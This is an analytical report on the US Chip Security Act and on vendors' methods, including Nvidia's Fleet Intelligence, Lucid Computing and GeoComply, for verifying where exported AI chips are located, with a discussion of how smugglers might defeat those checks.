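Even an honest audit shows where chips are only on the day of the visit, as in CNAS's Malaysian example. With one audit a year, a smuggler who moved the chips the next day could have nearly a year before anyone noticed. A daily ping could reveal within a day that chips had stopped responding, though someone would still have to find out why.

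Unlike signal timing, audits can cover chips that are switched off or still in their boxes. Commerce could combine the two, using missed pings to decide where to send inspectors. The June version expressly allows combining mechanisms but would not require it, so scheduled visits might be an exporter's only obligation.

### The industry's objection and Foster's account

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade group of American chip companies, calls the mandate "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025 it wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee with the technology lobby TechNet and other industry groups. Transformer reports that they asked for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation, and warned that the requirements could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals".

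The industry had good reasons to worry about the original bill. No public test appears to have shown signed, timed location checks working on large numbers of exported chips. But the May text would have made a working mechanism a condition of export within 180 days, so a late or faulty product could have stopped lawful sales to every foreign customer. Critics pointed out that major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years.

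The burden would fall mainly on honest buyers, who would have to explain slow replies, while a smuggler could disconnect the chips and disappear. Foreign customers might also distrust American chips that report their location, and opponents warn that the reporting software could give attackers a way in. If foreign customers moved to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, American companies would lose sales and the US government would have fewer chips to track.

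Some of these points apply less to the 2026 versions. The June text doubles the original deadline, requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law, and directs Commerce to study costs and consult companies first. This is close to the review the industry groups wanted, except that Congress would pass the mandate before seeing the results.

The argument about chip architecture also depends on new hardware being necessary, whereas IAPS and James Petrie expected a software update to be enough. In one estimate, IAPS said a systematic rollout could take as little as six months.

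The landmark servers don't look expensive either. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Avellar and Grunewald later gave the same range. The upper figure is about a fortieth of the $510 million worth of servers that the Supermicro group allegedly moved in three weeks. The estimate excludes the costs that concern the industry most, which are what chip companies would spend on engineering and what they might lose in sales.

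Foster's account bears on the claim that the bill's tracking requirements are infeasible. He said Nvidia had privately told him they were technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 MIT Technology Review article. Foster had nothing in writing from the company, and Nvidia did not comment. As a sponsor of the bill, he also has an interest in making it look practical.

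His account is still plausible. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its own tracking software. Nvidia would find it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible while requiring customers to use it. But neither the announcement nor a private assurance to Foster is evidence of how often the checks would wrongly flag honest customers or how well they would withstand a determined smuggler, so it is still fair to call them "untested" in those respects.

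### The defence bill in December 2026

The National Defense Authorization Act sets US defence policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so legislators try to attach other bills to it. In August 2025, Huizenga drafted a version of the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the previous year's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*), but the Chip Security Act did not become law.

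In July 2026 the Chip Security Act was combined with two other chip bills in a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item posted by Senator Jim Banks's office. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

The three bills compete for legislators' attention more than they conflict. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes their contents as of 4 December. The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks champions, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its version 42 to 2 in January, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch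 company ASML, and give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls.

For vendors, the AI Overwatch Act matters more than the MATCH Act. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and that this might not last much longer. The AI Overwatch Act would give vendors some assurance that the restrictions will continue, because it would put a ban into law. But if it and the Chip Security Act both took effect at the end of 2026, the ban's 18-month minimum would end in mid-2028, about six months after the Chip Security Act's main deadline.

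Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act also includes language aimed at Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres, which location-verification products do not detect.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, publicly backed the three bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill, and Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed. Shortly afterward, his committee questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about smuggling, Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

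Agreement among leaders does not guarantee that the bills will become law. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill that included the Gain AI Act, a provision favouring American buyers of AI chips, according to Baker Botts's *"America First" for AI Chips*. Nvidia lobbied against the provision with White House backing, and negotiators removed it from the final bill. At the December hearing, Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

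By 4 December 2026 negotiators had not released the final text of the new defence bill, though Bloomberg expected it within days. The details matter to vendors because, under the June version, Commerce could accept periodic audits from an exporter whose chips carried no tag. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said at the hearing that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits the broader versions of 2026.

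## Specialist vendors, 2025 and 2026: Lucid Computing, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis

The specialist companies Lucid Computing and GeoComply offer to check where AI chips are by timing signals from landmark servers. In June 2026, Multibeam and Fortaegis joined GeoComply in urging Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which could bring all of them customers. Nvidia is a powerful competitor. It is requiring cloud operators outside the United States to run its own free service, Fleet Intelligence, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

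Lucid and GeoComply do not make AI chips, so they have to use the device keys that Nvidia or another designer has built in. They also need to show that the chip holding the key is the machine whose reply the landmark server timed. Both companies have publicly explained how a chip proves its identity, but neither has clearly explained how it links that proof to the timing.

### Lucid Computing

Lucid was incorporated in Delaware in December 2024 and had about fifteen staff by November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), a post on an investment blog. The company sells evidence about AI workloads, such as which model ran, on what hardware and in which country. Export control is only one possible use of this evidence. A European hospital, for example, might want it to show that its patients' data never left the EU.

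Lucid's product keeps a registry of enrolled AI chips, checks their locations with a network of landmark servers, and matches the results to rules such as the EU's data protection law and US export controls. Lucid also rents out its own computing power, on machines that already have the verification system.

The registry records where each chip should be, so that a location check can be compared with it. A chip found in Jakarta, for example, is suspicious only if it is registered somewhere else, such as Singapore. The unsigned follow-up to the IAPS report recommended a registry for this reason, and also recommended that owners report when they sell or retire a chip. Without those reports, an investigator could not tell whether a chip had been scrapped or sent to China.

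#### What the attestation proves

Lucid's published guides say most about confidential computing, which isolates the customer's software from the machine's owner. Lucid Computing's *Independent Attestation Verification* explains how a customer can check such a machine:

1. The customer downloads the machine's attestation, which contains a random number to show that it is recent.
2. The customer obtains certificates from the company that made the processor and uses them to confirm that a genuine chip signed the attestation.
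3. The customer compares the hashes in the attestation with those of the approved software. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code.

The second step doesn't require trusting Lucid, because AMD, Intel and Nvidia each let outsiders check the signatures of their own chips. For GPUs, the customer sends the evidence to Nvidia's attestation service, so Lucid relies on a company that offers a competing product for free. The guide covers Nvidia GPUs from the H100 onward, as well as AMD and Intel server processors, but it has no procedure for AMD's AI chips, which compete with Nvidia's.

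Lucid acknowledges that the third step requires some trust in the company, which publishes the list of approved hashes. It also warns that an attestation describes a machine at a single moment and cannot rule out a flaw in the hardware.

None of the three steps measures distance. A genuine H100 in Shenzhen that ran the approved software would pass them all.

#### Connecting the attestation to the timing

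The guide does not explain how Lucid connects these attestations to its landmark servers. A landmark server could supply the random number for the attestation and time the reply. But a machine needs time to prepare an attestation, and a 10 ms variation in that time could add 1,000 km to the radius at fibre speed.

A faster method would use the attestation to certify a second key, which the isolated software could use to sign short messages quickly. The landmark servers would then time those signatures. Lucid Computing's *AI Passports* describes such a key, but Lucid uses it to sign records of what an AI application has done.

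If Lucid did the same for timing, it would still have to show that the AI chip was in the same machine as the second key. The isolated software may run on the server's main processor, so without that proof an operator could use a processor in Singapore to pass the location check for a GPU in Shenzhen.

The AI Passport is a signed certificate that an application's users can inspect. It lists the type of secure hardware and the active safety checks, and includes the attestation. If the application uses a model on another company's servers, such as OpenAI's, Lucid marks the passport "partially verified" because it cannot attest to that hardware.

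Lucid tells customers that a passport also lets users see where their data is, but the passport fields it lists do not include a measured location or a signal delay. A passport is valid for 30 days by default. Someone could move a server to another continent in that time, so a location result would need renewing much more often.

#### Customers and funding

In April 2026 Lucid Computing's *Lucid Developer Platform* described the platform as a "private alpha", an early version open only to invited users. By November the company said it had its first commercial contracts, though Nexithon Technologies names none of the customers. The company's revenue came from engineering projects and renting out computing power.

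Lucid raised a $13 million seed round that month. Its investors include Juniper Ventures, Halcyon Futures, Lionheart Ventures (which has also invested in Anthropic) and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, founded by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Acheter-Louer.fr, a French property-media group, paid $249,992 for 0.24% of Lucid. That implies a valuation of about $104 million, but the stake is 0.24% only if investors took up the entire round.

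Part of the money is for first deployments with AI laboratories, data-centre operators and public bodies, so those deployments were apparently still to come.

Lucid's researchers acknowledge that the system can verify only enrolled hardware and cannot find a hidden cluster. Cloud companies that want European customers have a reason to enrol their chips, but smugglers do not. The registry would therefore help enforce export controls mainly if the US government or the exporter made enrolment a condition of sale.

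### Lucid's European testbed

Lucid is building a testbed for verification technology inside a government-funded research institute in Europe. Its undated post *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the project but does not name the institute.

Lucid builds the system and fixes its faults, and the institute runs the attacks on it. The institute writes the test plan without Lucid reviewing it in advance. Before testing begins, the two sides agree on how to publish the results, including any failures. Lucid therefore cannot choose easy attacks or hide successful ones, which are common problems when vendors test their own products.

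The first version adds equipment to two servers, each with eight H100s, that continue to do the institute's ordinary work. It is meant to check where computing takes place, what the chips are being used for and which AI model they are running. The main pieces of equipment are:

- a control board that starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware of its components, establishes the server's identity and signs readings of its power use
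- a programmable network card and a traffic limiter, which monitor and restrict what enters and leaves
- a computer called the assurance node, which compares these signals with a signed list of the jobs the servers are supposed to run

An operator could declare that its chips are only answering users' questions while using them to train a new model. The power readings or network traffic might then not match the declared jobs, and the assurance node should flag the difference. The node would not keep a copy of the traffic, because Lucid wants outsiders to be able to check agreed facts without seeing customers' data or the model.

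For location, the testbed uses a simpler method, in which the control board shows which server is replying and an audit checks where that server is. Lucid does not mention signal timing in its description of the testbed, and it lists location verification among the technologies it is still developing. The first round of attacks may therefore show whether someone can fake a server's identity, but is unlikely to show how well the landmark servers work.

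#### The acceptance targets

Lucid has set four targets for the system:

- It should estimate the amount of computing from power use with an error of no more than 10% against H100 benchmarks.
- It should detect an unauthorised change in the GPUs' location.
- It should detect network traffic above approved limits.
- Lucid should fix every security flaw rated high or critical that the tests uncover.

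The location target doesn't specify a distance, a deadline for detecting a move or a limit on false alarms. The system could meet it by detecting that someone had removed a GPU from its server, without learning where the GPU had gone. That would still be useful in a case like the Malaysian one CNAS described, in which the chips were moved after passing inspection. But it would not show whether Lucid can tell if a chip is in Singapore or Shenzhen.

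The institute's team will try to replace the memory chips that hold firmware, break in through debugging ports, forge attestations, falsify power readings and physically tamper with the equipment. These attacks are relevant to smuggling because a smuggler who owns a server can open it and work on it for as long as necessary.

The project is due to last 18 months, and no results appear to be public. Even if it succeeds completely, it would cover only 16 GPUs at a site whose operator had agreed to take part. Lucid says nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and that the hardest parts are the number of added devices and the need to check their installation.

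Requiring exporters to include the added equipment may also be hard because the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act limits hardware mandates. A data-centre operator could install Lucid's control board and network card voluntarily, and Lucid plans to publish an open design that others could use.

### GeoComply

GeoComply has spent more than 15 years checking where people are when they use restricted online services. Its clients include the betting company FanDuel, Amazon Prime Video and the BBC, according to Perlo's *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (NBC News, 2026). A betting company may be licensed in one US state but not in the next, so it needs to know which state a customer is in.

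GeoComply now presents checking the location of chips as another use for the same expertise. In February 2026 it published a report with the American Security Fund, a non-profit that promotes American leadership in technology. The report urges Congress to pass the Chip Security Act and make location checks a core part of export controls.

GeoComply argues that if location checks can support financial sanctions, they can support chip controls too. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control recommends that companies use location data to avoid serving people in sanctioned countries. Over five years, the office and other US authorities imposed billions of dollars in fines on financial institutions that had served such people.

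Blocking GeoComply's location check prevents a gambler from placing a bet, but a smuggler who does the same still has a working chip unless the exporter has made it shut down after a failed check. GeoComply also has less information about a chip's location than a phone's, because it has to rely on signal timing instead of satellite positioning.

#### What the checks might catch

The report cites an article in The Information alleging that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used Blackwell chips that had passed inspection in data centres in other countries before someone dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. Regular pings would have gone unanswered once the chips were unplugged, which could have alerted investigators before the chips reached China.

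GeoComply's argument about the H200 is weaker. The United States allows some licensed Chinese buyers to have this chip, and GeoComply says location checks remain useful because military users and many state-owned companies are not allowed to have it. But signal timing cannot distinguish a licensed company from a military laboratory in the same city. Signal timing is more useful for Blackwell chips, which were banned throughout China when GeoComply published the report.

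#### Does GeoComply time the signature?

In GeoComply's design, the chip signs a challenge with its device key. If the signature is valid, the chip can connect to landmark servers, which GeoComply calls "Ground Truth". Trusted organisations would control these servers in friendly countries. The servers then ping the chip to estimate its location. They also ping one another, which should reveal a server that someone has moved or compromised.

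The report does not say whether the chip signs each timed reply. If it does not, a smuggler could use one machine to prove the chip is genuine and another to fake its location. For example, a chip in Shenzhen could sign the challenge, which is not timed, while an ordinary computer in Singapore answers the pings within 3 ms. The system would then wrongly place the AI chip in or near Singapore.

An encrypted connection would make the trick harder, since the Singapore computer would need the connection's secret keys. But the smuggler controls the server's ordinary processor, which handles the connection, and might be able to copy the keys to Singapore. The 2024 IAPS design avoids this weakness by timing the signature itself.

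GeoComply's claim that nobody can make a chip appear closer than it is therefore depends on a detail the report leaves out.

GeoComply's product page, *Location verification for export controls*, does not mention a device key. On the public evidence, GeoComply proposes to tie a chip's identity to its key but has not shown that it also ties the timing to the key, though its product may do so. Signing every timed reply would probably require help from a chip designer such as Nvidia, and GeoComply does not name one as a partner.

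#### What GeoComply has put on sale

GeoComply's product page describes checks at the level of a country or other jurisdiction. The company says the results help determine whether a device is in its declared location, a high-risk region or a country of concern. That is close to the test in the 2026 versions of the Chip Security Act.

GeoComply also flags traffic relayed through VPNs or proxies. Neither could defeat a properly signed and timed check, but detecting them could still help an exporter decide which slow replies to investigate first.

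Customers can adjust the level of risk that triggers an alert and decide what happens next. This would help an exporter whose buyers have poor internet connections, but an exporter could also choose a lenient setting to protect its sales. Commerce could prevent that by setting a minimum standard. The unsigned follow-up suggested comparing measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip, which would reduce false alarms without accepting slower replies.

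GeoComply invites exporters to book a demonstration. It does not name any customer that uses the service for chips, and neither its report nor the product page gives an accuracy figure or test result. The company says its technology is on more than 200 million devices, but does not say that any are AI chips.

The closest independent evidence comes from Alpay and Alpay, whose measurements of a rented B200 also rejected all 11 decoy sites. Their result supports the general idea of locating a server by signal delay, but they did not test GeoComply's landmark servers or the link between the timing and the chip.

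### The June 2026 letter, Multibeam and Fortaegis

On 18 June 2026, six companies wrote to the leaders of Congress in support of the Chip Security Act. NBC News, which saw the letter, names GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis among the six. The companies called the bill's requirements "technically feasible" and "strategically necessary".

They also argued in the letter that the bill would be good for chip companies, because exporters would get faster approvals, larger deals and access to new markets if governments and customers could be confident that chips would stay where they were meant to be. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, still opposed the bill.

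Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, made a case similar to the companies' in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, saying that verification could allow the United States to ship more chips to countries it only partly trusts. This is plausible, but a location check would not speed up exports if BIS continued to review each licence in the same way.

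The signatories have a commercial interest in the bill, which NBC News notes would probably benefit them. Their technical claims could still be correct, but this interest makes independent tests more important.

Kip Levin, GeoComply's chief executive, told NBC News that the technology could confirm that "chips remain with authorized users, in authorized locations". Signal timing can help confirm only where a chip is, not who is using it. At the end of May, BIS had announced that it was closing a potential loophole that let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries buy advanced chips. A chip sold to such a subsidiary could have passed every location check because it would have been where the seller said it was.

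NBC News describes the signatories as specialists in tracking international shipments of sensitive technology. This description doesn't make clear whether Multibeam and Fortaegis supply location checks, chip identities or both, and signing the letter doesn't show that either has a working product for AI chips. A company that sold only secure identities could also gain from the bill, because location checks depend on them.

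### Other suppliers

Infineon, a German chip maker, offers a way to verify a chip's identity but not its location. It puts a secret key in each chip at the factory so a buyer can confirm where the chip came from and check for tampering along the way. Erik Wood, who works on product security there, told Semiconductor Engineering that in 2020 the company considered adding location tracking. The plan would have used secure rooms at a subcontractor's site for final programming and testing, raising the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5.

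That increase would be prohibitive for a cheap chip but trivial for an AI chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars. The estimate also applies only to Infineon's manufacturing plan. A software update to a chip that already has a secure key would not need those rooms.

Rambus, an American company that designs security processors, suggests that the chip could measure its own distance from trusted servers as it starts up. Scott Best, its senior director of silicon security, pointed out that the owner of a private data centre could set up fake Google servers beside the chip. The chip's measurements might then wrongly place it only 5 ms from a real Google server. To prevent this, Best proposes that the chip authenticate the servers' messages before using the times.

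Checking a chip's location at start-up makes sense because a smuggler normally has to switch the chip off to move it. But outsiders would have to trust the chip's own measurement. Best said Rambus's security processors could support this approach, and claimed only that it could tell North America from northeast Asia "to a limited degree". He did not name an AI chip that uses it.

Caspia Technologies checks whether systems have stayed together. Mark Tehranipoor, its co-founder and a professor at the University of Florida, said neighbouring systems ping one another, so removing one alerts the rest. This reveals less about a customer than tracking the systems' location would, and could catch someone who took a few servers from a working data centre.

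The method does not show where the group is, as Tehranipoor acknowledged, so a smuggler could move all the systems together. In the Supermicro case, a logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers and sent them on to China, so they may never have had neighbouring systems in Southeast Asia that could report them missing.

Some suppliers could use radio signals instead, but Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys doubts that this would work well. Someone would have to maintain an up-to-date map of wifi hotspots and other fixed transmitters, and determined users could easily defeat the system. He is also concerned about battery life, which matters less for AI chips because they run on mains power. However, few data centres would want to add radio receivers to their servers.

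EigenCloud's *Verifying the Physical World* describes Witness Chain's location checks for decentralised networks, which pay participants to provide computing power, storage or internet access. Some networks pay more in particular regions, so a participant can profit by lying about where a machine is. The checks might be adaptable to exported chips, but EigenCloud presents them as a service for these networks.

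The table compares the companies that supply or promote technology for chips. "None found" means no independent test of the company's location product turned up in public sources.

| Firm | Method | Stage | Independent test | Named customer for chip checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid Computing | Confidential computing, attestation and landmark servers | Private alpha in April 2026; first contracts by November | Planned at a European institute; no public results | None |
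| GeoComply | Signal timing, with detection of VPNs and proxies | On offer; demonstrations on request | None found | None |
| Multibeam | Not established | Signed the June 2026 letter | Not established | Not established |
| Fortaegis | Not established | Signed the June 2026 letter | Not established | Not established |
| Rambus | Chip times authenticated servers at start-up | Proposed use of its security processors | None found | None |
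| Caspia Technologies | Neighbouring systems ping one another | Technology exists, according to its co-founder | None found | None |
| Infineon | Factory-installed key; proves identity, not location | In use for proof of origin | Not applicable to location | None |

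## Nvidia's location software, from private demonstrations in 2025 to release in May 2026

Nvidia writes its chips' firmware and drivers, so it is better placed than Lucid or GeoComply to make a chip sign a timed reply. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could estimate which country a chip was in. This work led to Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia released for general use in May 2026. In November Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to run it.

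Nvidia has published instructions for customers to enter their machines' locations themselves, but it has not confirmed that the service measures location or published an explanation of how it would.

### The announcement of December 2025

The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters report based on unnamed sources and an unnamed Nvidia official. According to the report, Nvidia had been demonstrating the software privately for some months, and customers would be able to install it as an optional update. The official said Nvidia had built it to let customers track their chips' overall computing performance. It would also estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet services can.

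That comparison doesn't give a distance, and many websites can identify little more than a visitor's country. The precision of Nvidia's estimate would depend on where its servers are, which it has not disclosed. If the nearest one were in California, a reply from Singapore, about 13,600 km away, would take at least 136 ms through fibre. A chip in Shenzhen, which is closer to California, could easily match that time.

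The sources also told Reuters that the software would use the confidential computing features of Nvidia's GPUs. It would come first to Blackwell chips, which have more security features for attestation than the two older generations, Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200) and Ampere (which includes the A100). Nvidia was still examining options for the older chips.

Nvidia said much less on the record. In a statement to Reuters, it described a service for monitoring the "health, integrity and inventory" of a customer's GPUs. In a blog post the same week, Nvidia said operators could track power use, temperature, errors and idle capacity, among other things. The post did not mention signal delay or smuggling, but it did say that operators could view their GPUs by "compute zones", which it defined as groups of machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location.

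Journalists nevertheless took the post as confirmation of the Reuters story. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described detecting chips' physical location as a possible deterrent to smuggling, but noted that customers had to opt in. Wccftech also presented the service as location verification and said Nvidia had confirmed it in a statement. An earlier Tom's Hardware article described the software as Nvidia's alternative to the hardware trackers that American legislators had proposed and Nvidia had opposed.

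### From GPU Health to Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia first offered the service as Nvidia GPU Health, in an early-access programme for selected customers, including Lambda and IREN, which rent out AI chips. The code for the part that customers install was public by 28 April 2026, the date of the version listed in Nvidia's *fleet-intelligence-agent* (2026). In May, Converge Digest, a trade publication, reported that the service had become generally available under its new name.

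Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence free to owners, operators and renters of its data-centre GPUs, and presents it as a way to avoid wasting money. In a large data centre, one overheated or faulty GPU can slow down a job running on many others, and the operator may not know which one is responsible. Lambda's chief scientific officer, Chuan Li, praised the service in Nvidia's release post for catching both failures and early warning signs.

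Nvidia's software can find faults, which gives honest operators a reason to install it apart from export controls. Lucid and GeoComply can't easily offer a similar reason. Smugglers have no use for a service that reports their chips to Nvidia, even if it is good at finding faults.

### How the service monitors a server

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data to a service that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia's *Usage* and Nvidia's *Configuration*, two pages of the agent's manual, describe the process:

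1. The operator obtains an enrolment token, a kind of password, from Nvidia's website and gives it to the agent.
2. The agent checks that the server has a supported GPU and suitable drivers. It then exchanges the token for a credential that it will use to send data.
3. Every minute, the agent sends telemetry, meaning routine measurements such as temperature, power use, memory errors and network activity.
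4. Every hour, it updates the server's inventory.
5. Every 24 hours, it collects an attestation from the GPUs and sends it for checking.

The agent takes most of its GPU measurements from Nvidia's existing management software and reads the rest from the operating system, according to Nvidia's *Architecture*. It should use less than 1% of the server's processor time.

Operators see the results on a web dashboard. A machine's page shows its hardware, software versions and current faults, along with graphs of past measurements. Operators can receive alerts by email or Slack. The service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

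The agent is open source, so customers can read the code to see what data it sends. They can also have it write the same data to a local file. But they cannot inspect the software that analyses the data, because it runs on Nvidia's own computers.

Operators can make the agent report once a day instead of once a minute, switch off attestation (the identity check), or route its traffic through a proxy, an intermediate computer that passes messages on. These options are normal in a monitoring tool. Many data centres, for example, need a proxy because they do not let their servers connect directly to the internet. However, a tool designed mainly to catch smugglers would not let operators switch off attestation.

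### The attestation check

The daily attestation tests whether a GPU is a genuine Nvidia product running firmware that Nvidia recognises. The agent gets a random number from Nvidia and requests the GPU's measurements of its firmware and settings. The GPU signs these with a device key, and a chain of certificates links that key to Nvidia.

The agent sends the signed evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares it with a reference integrity manifest, a list of the measurements a GPU should produce. Nvidia creates a manifest whenever it builds a new firmware version. The service then reports a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence. Operators can also run the check whenever they like.

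The tool that collects the evidence can read it from a saved file, according to Nvidia's *Command Reference*. But an old file should not pass, because the attestation service checks that the evidence contains the right random number.

The check would have exposed the dummy servers in the Supermicro case, but it does not show where a genuine chip is.

A pass also doesn't verify the agent itself, because the results that Nvidia lists for each GPU cover its hardware and firmware but not the program that reports them. Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, a set of instructions for some versions of Linux, specifies that this attestation is for machines that are not in confidential computing mode. So although the service uses signing technology from confidential computing, as Reuters's sources had indicated, the agent runs as ordinary software that the machine's owner can alter.

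### Which chips the service covers

At its general release, Fleet Intelligence supported Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, as well as Hopper and Blackwell. Nvidia later added two older generations, according to the release notes in its *Fleet Intelligence*.

| Generation | Examples | Monitoring | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Added in version 1.4 | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40, L40S | Added in version 1.4 | No |
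| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200 | Yes | Yes |
| Rubin | Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

Fleet Intelligence does not use attestations from Hopper chips. This is a serious gap in a tool against smuggling, because Hopper includes the H100, the chip on which IAPS based its 2024 design. Hopper chips can produce attestations, and Lucid's guide explains how to check them through Nvidia's own attestation service.

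For a Hopper chip, Nvidia therefore has to rely on the serial number the agent reports. If an operator sold an H100 to a Chinese buyer and altered the agent to keep reporting that chip's serial number, Nvidia would have no daily signature to check the report against.

The service's reports can be wrong even when no one is trying to deceive. Version 1.3 fixed a fault that had caused the service to list duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips, part of the Blackwell generation. Anyone comparing Nvidia's sales records with the chips in a data centre would need correct serial numbers.

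### Is the location measured or declared?

The only method Nvidia has documented is declaration, in which the operator enters the chip's location. Nvidia has not documented a way to measure location from signal delays or other evidence that the operator doesn't supply.

In version 1.1, operators created compute zones on the dashboard and assigned machines to them by hand. A zone could stand for a data centre, a state or a country. Since version 1.4.2, zones have been "agent-managed", but the operator still types the zone's name into the command that enrols the server, and the agent does not work out where it is. Nvidia's *Releases*, the agent's list of changes, includes the new setting but has no entry about measuring location.

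The name is optional. If the operator leaves it out, the dashboard lists the machine as "Unassigned", as Nvidia's *Inventory* explains.

Compute zones also have GPS coordinates, which customers can edit, according to Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging*. Nvidia's *Update compute zone* gives the format for doing this automatically. An administrator can enter a country, region, city, latitude and longitude. The instructions don't require evidence that the coordinates are true. A company with servers in Shenzhen could apparently call its zone "Singapore" and give it coordinates in Singapore.

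But the service may also have another source of location information. Nvidia's *Get detailed node information*, which describes the data held on each machine, lists the machine's own location as well as the name of its compute zone. Version 1.9 of the service renamed two separate fields, one for a machine's location and one for its zone's. Nvidia does not explain how it fills in the machine's location, and it could be copying the zone's coordinates.

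Nvidia records the machine's public internet address and could also look it up in a commercial database. This would give what Reuters called "a sense of the chip's location", about as precise as other internet services can get. An operator could defeat the lookup by routing the agent's traffic through a proxy.

The remaining possibility is signal delay, the method that the Nvidia official described to Reuters. The agent's published code gives little sign of it. The code has packages for tasks such as attestation, enrolment and exporting data, but none for location. The components that an operator can switch on and off include temperature, power and network monitoring, and none of them measures delays to landmark servers.

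Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* mentions pings only as a way for an operator to test whether a server can reach Nvidia, and warns that a firewall may block them. Version 1.5 added measurements of delay in the flow of machine data to Nvidia, which the release notes describe as a way to monitor performance and find faults.

Nvidia could still be measuring response times even though the agent contains no timing code. Its servers exchange messages with every agent and could time the replies without any special code at the customer's end. Nobody outside the company could examine that part of the system, because it would be on Nvidia's side.

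The only public evidence that Nvidia's software measures location is one official's description of the product in December 2025, before its release. Foster said Nvidia privately called tracking doable, but that does not show which method the service uses. A search of public sources found no independent test of Fleet Intelligence's location data, and Nvidia has not published an accuracy figure. Nvidia could clarify whether the location is measured by stating how the service gets it and whether a customer can change it.

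### Is the timing tied to the signature?

In the 2024 IAPS design, the chip signs the timed message. Fleet Intelligence already has some of what this would require, because Nvidia issues a random number and a Blackwell chip signs evidence containing it.

The attestation results include the random number, the chip's type and firmware version, and whether the signature and certificates are valid. They do not include a location or round-trip time. The machine's location and internet address appear elsewhere in its record.

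The results include the time the attestation service issued them, but only in whole seconds, which is far too coarse for locating a chip.

The agent's own attestation record also includes when the random number was refreshed, according to a code listing on pkg.go.dev, a site that documents open-source software. This can help show that the evidence is recent. If Nvidia subtracted that time from the time the evidence arrived, the result would include the time the server took to collect and send the evidence, as well as the signal's travel time. The server's delay is likely to vary by far more than the few milliseconds' difference in travel time between neighbouring countries.

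If Nvidia times other messages from the server, one machine could supply the attestation while another answers the timed messages, as in GeoComply's published design. Nvidia could prevent this by having the chip quickly sign a short reply, but it has not announced that it does.

Since version 1.5, customers have also been able to request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature, which could make the report seem more certain than it is. The report includes each machine's location, serial numbers, internet address and date of enrolment, according to Nvidia's *Get inventory report*.

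The signature shows that the report came from Nvidia's service and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entries are true. If the location in the report comes from the compute zone, a customer could enter a false location there and receive a report signed by Nvidia that repeats it.

A signed inventory could matter under the Chip Security Act, because it would be a convenient way for companies to support the periodic statements that the June 2026 version would let Commerce accept. The bill lists ping-based location verification separately. Fleet Intelligence would have to time the chips' replies to qualify as that, and Nvidia has not publicly shown that it does.

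### When a chip stops reporting

The agent regularly sends a signal to show that it is running. When the signals stop, the service marks the machine as offline and shows when the agent last checked in. The service does the same for any missing or unrecognised signal, according to Nvidia's *Get nodes overview and states*. A chart added in version 1.8 shows the percentage of machines online over the past ten days.

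A smuggler who unplugs a rack of servers therefore leaves a visible gap. Removing a single GPU from a working server should also show up, because the inventory lists each GPU separately. In CNAS's Malaysian example, the operator's dashboard would have shown many machines going offline.

But a machine can go offline for innocent reasons, such as a repair, a power cut or a change to the firewall. An operator can also unenrol a server with a single command, which deletes the agent's credentials and stops it from sending data. Nvidia recommends this command for machines being retired. A retired server and a smuggled one would look much the same from outside unless someone asked for proof of disposal.

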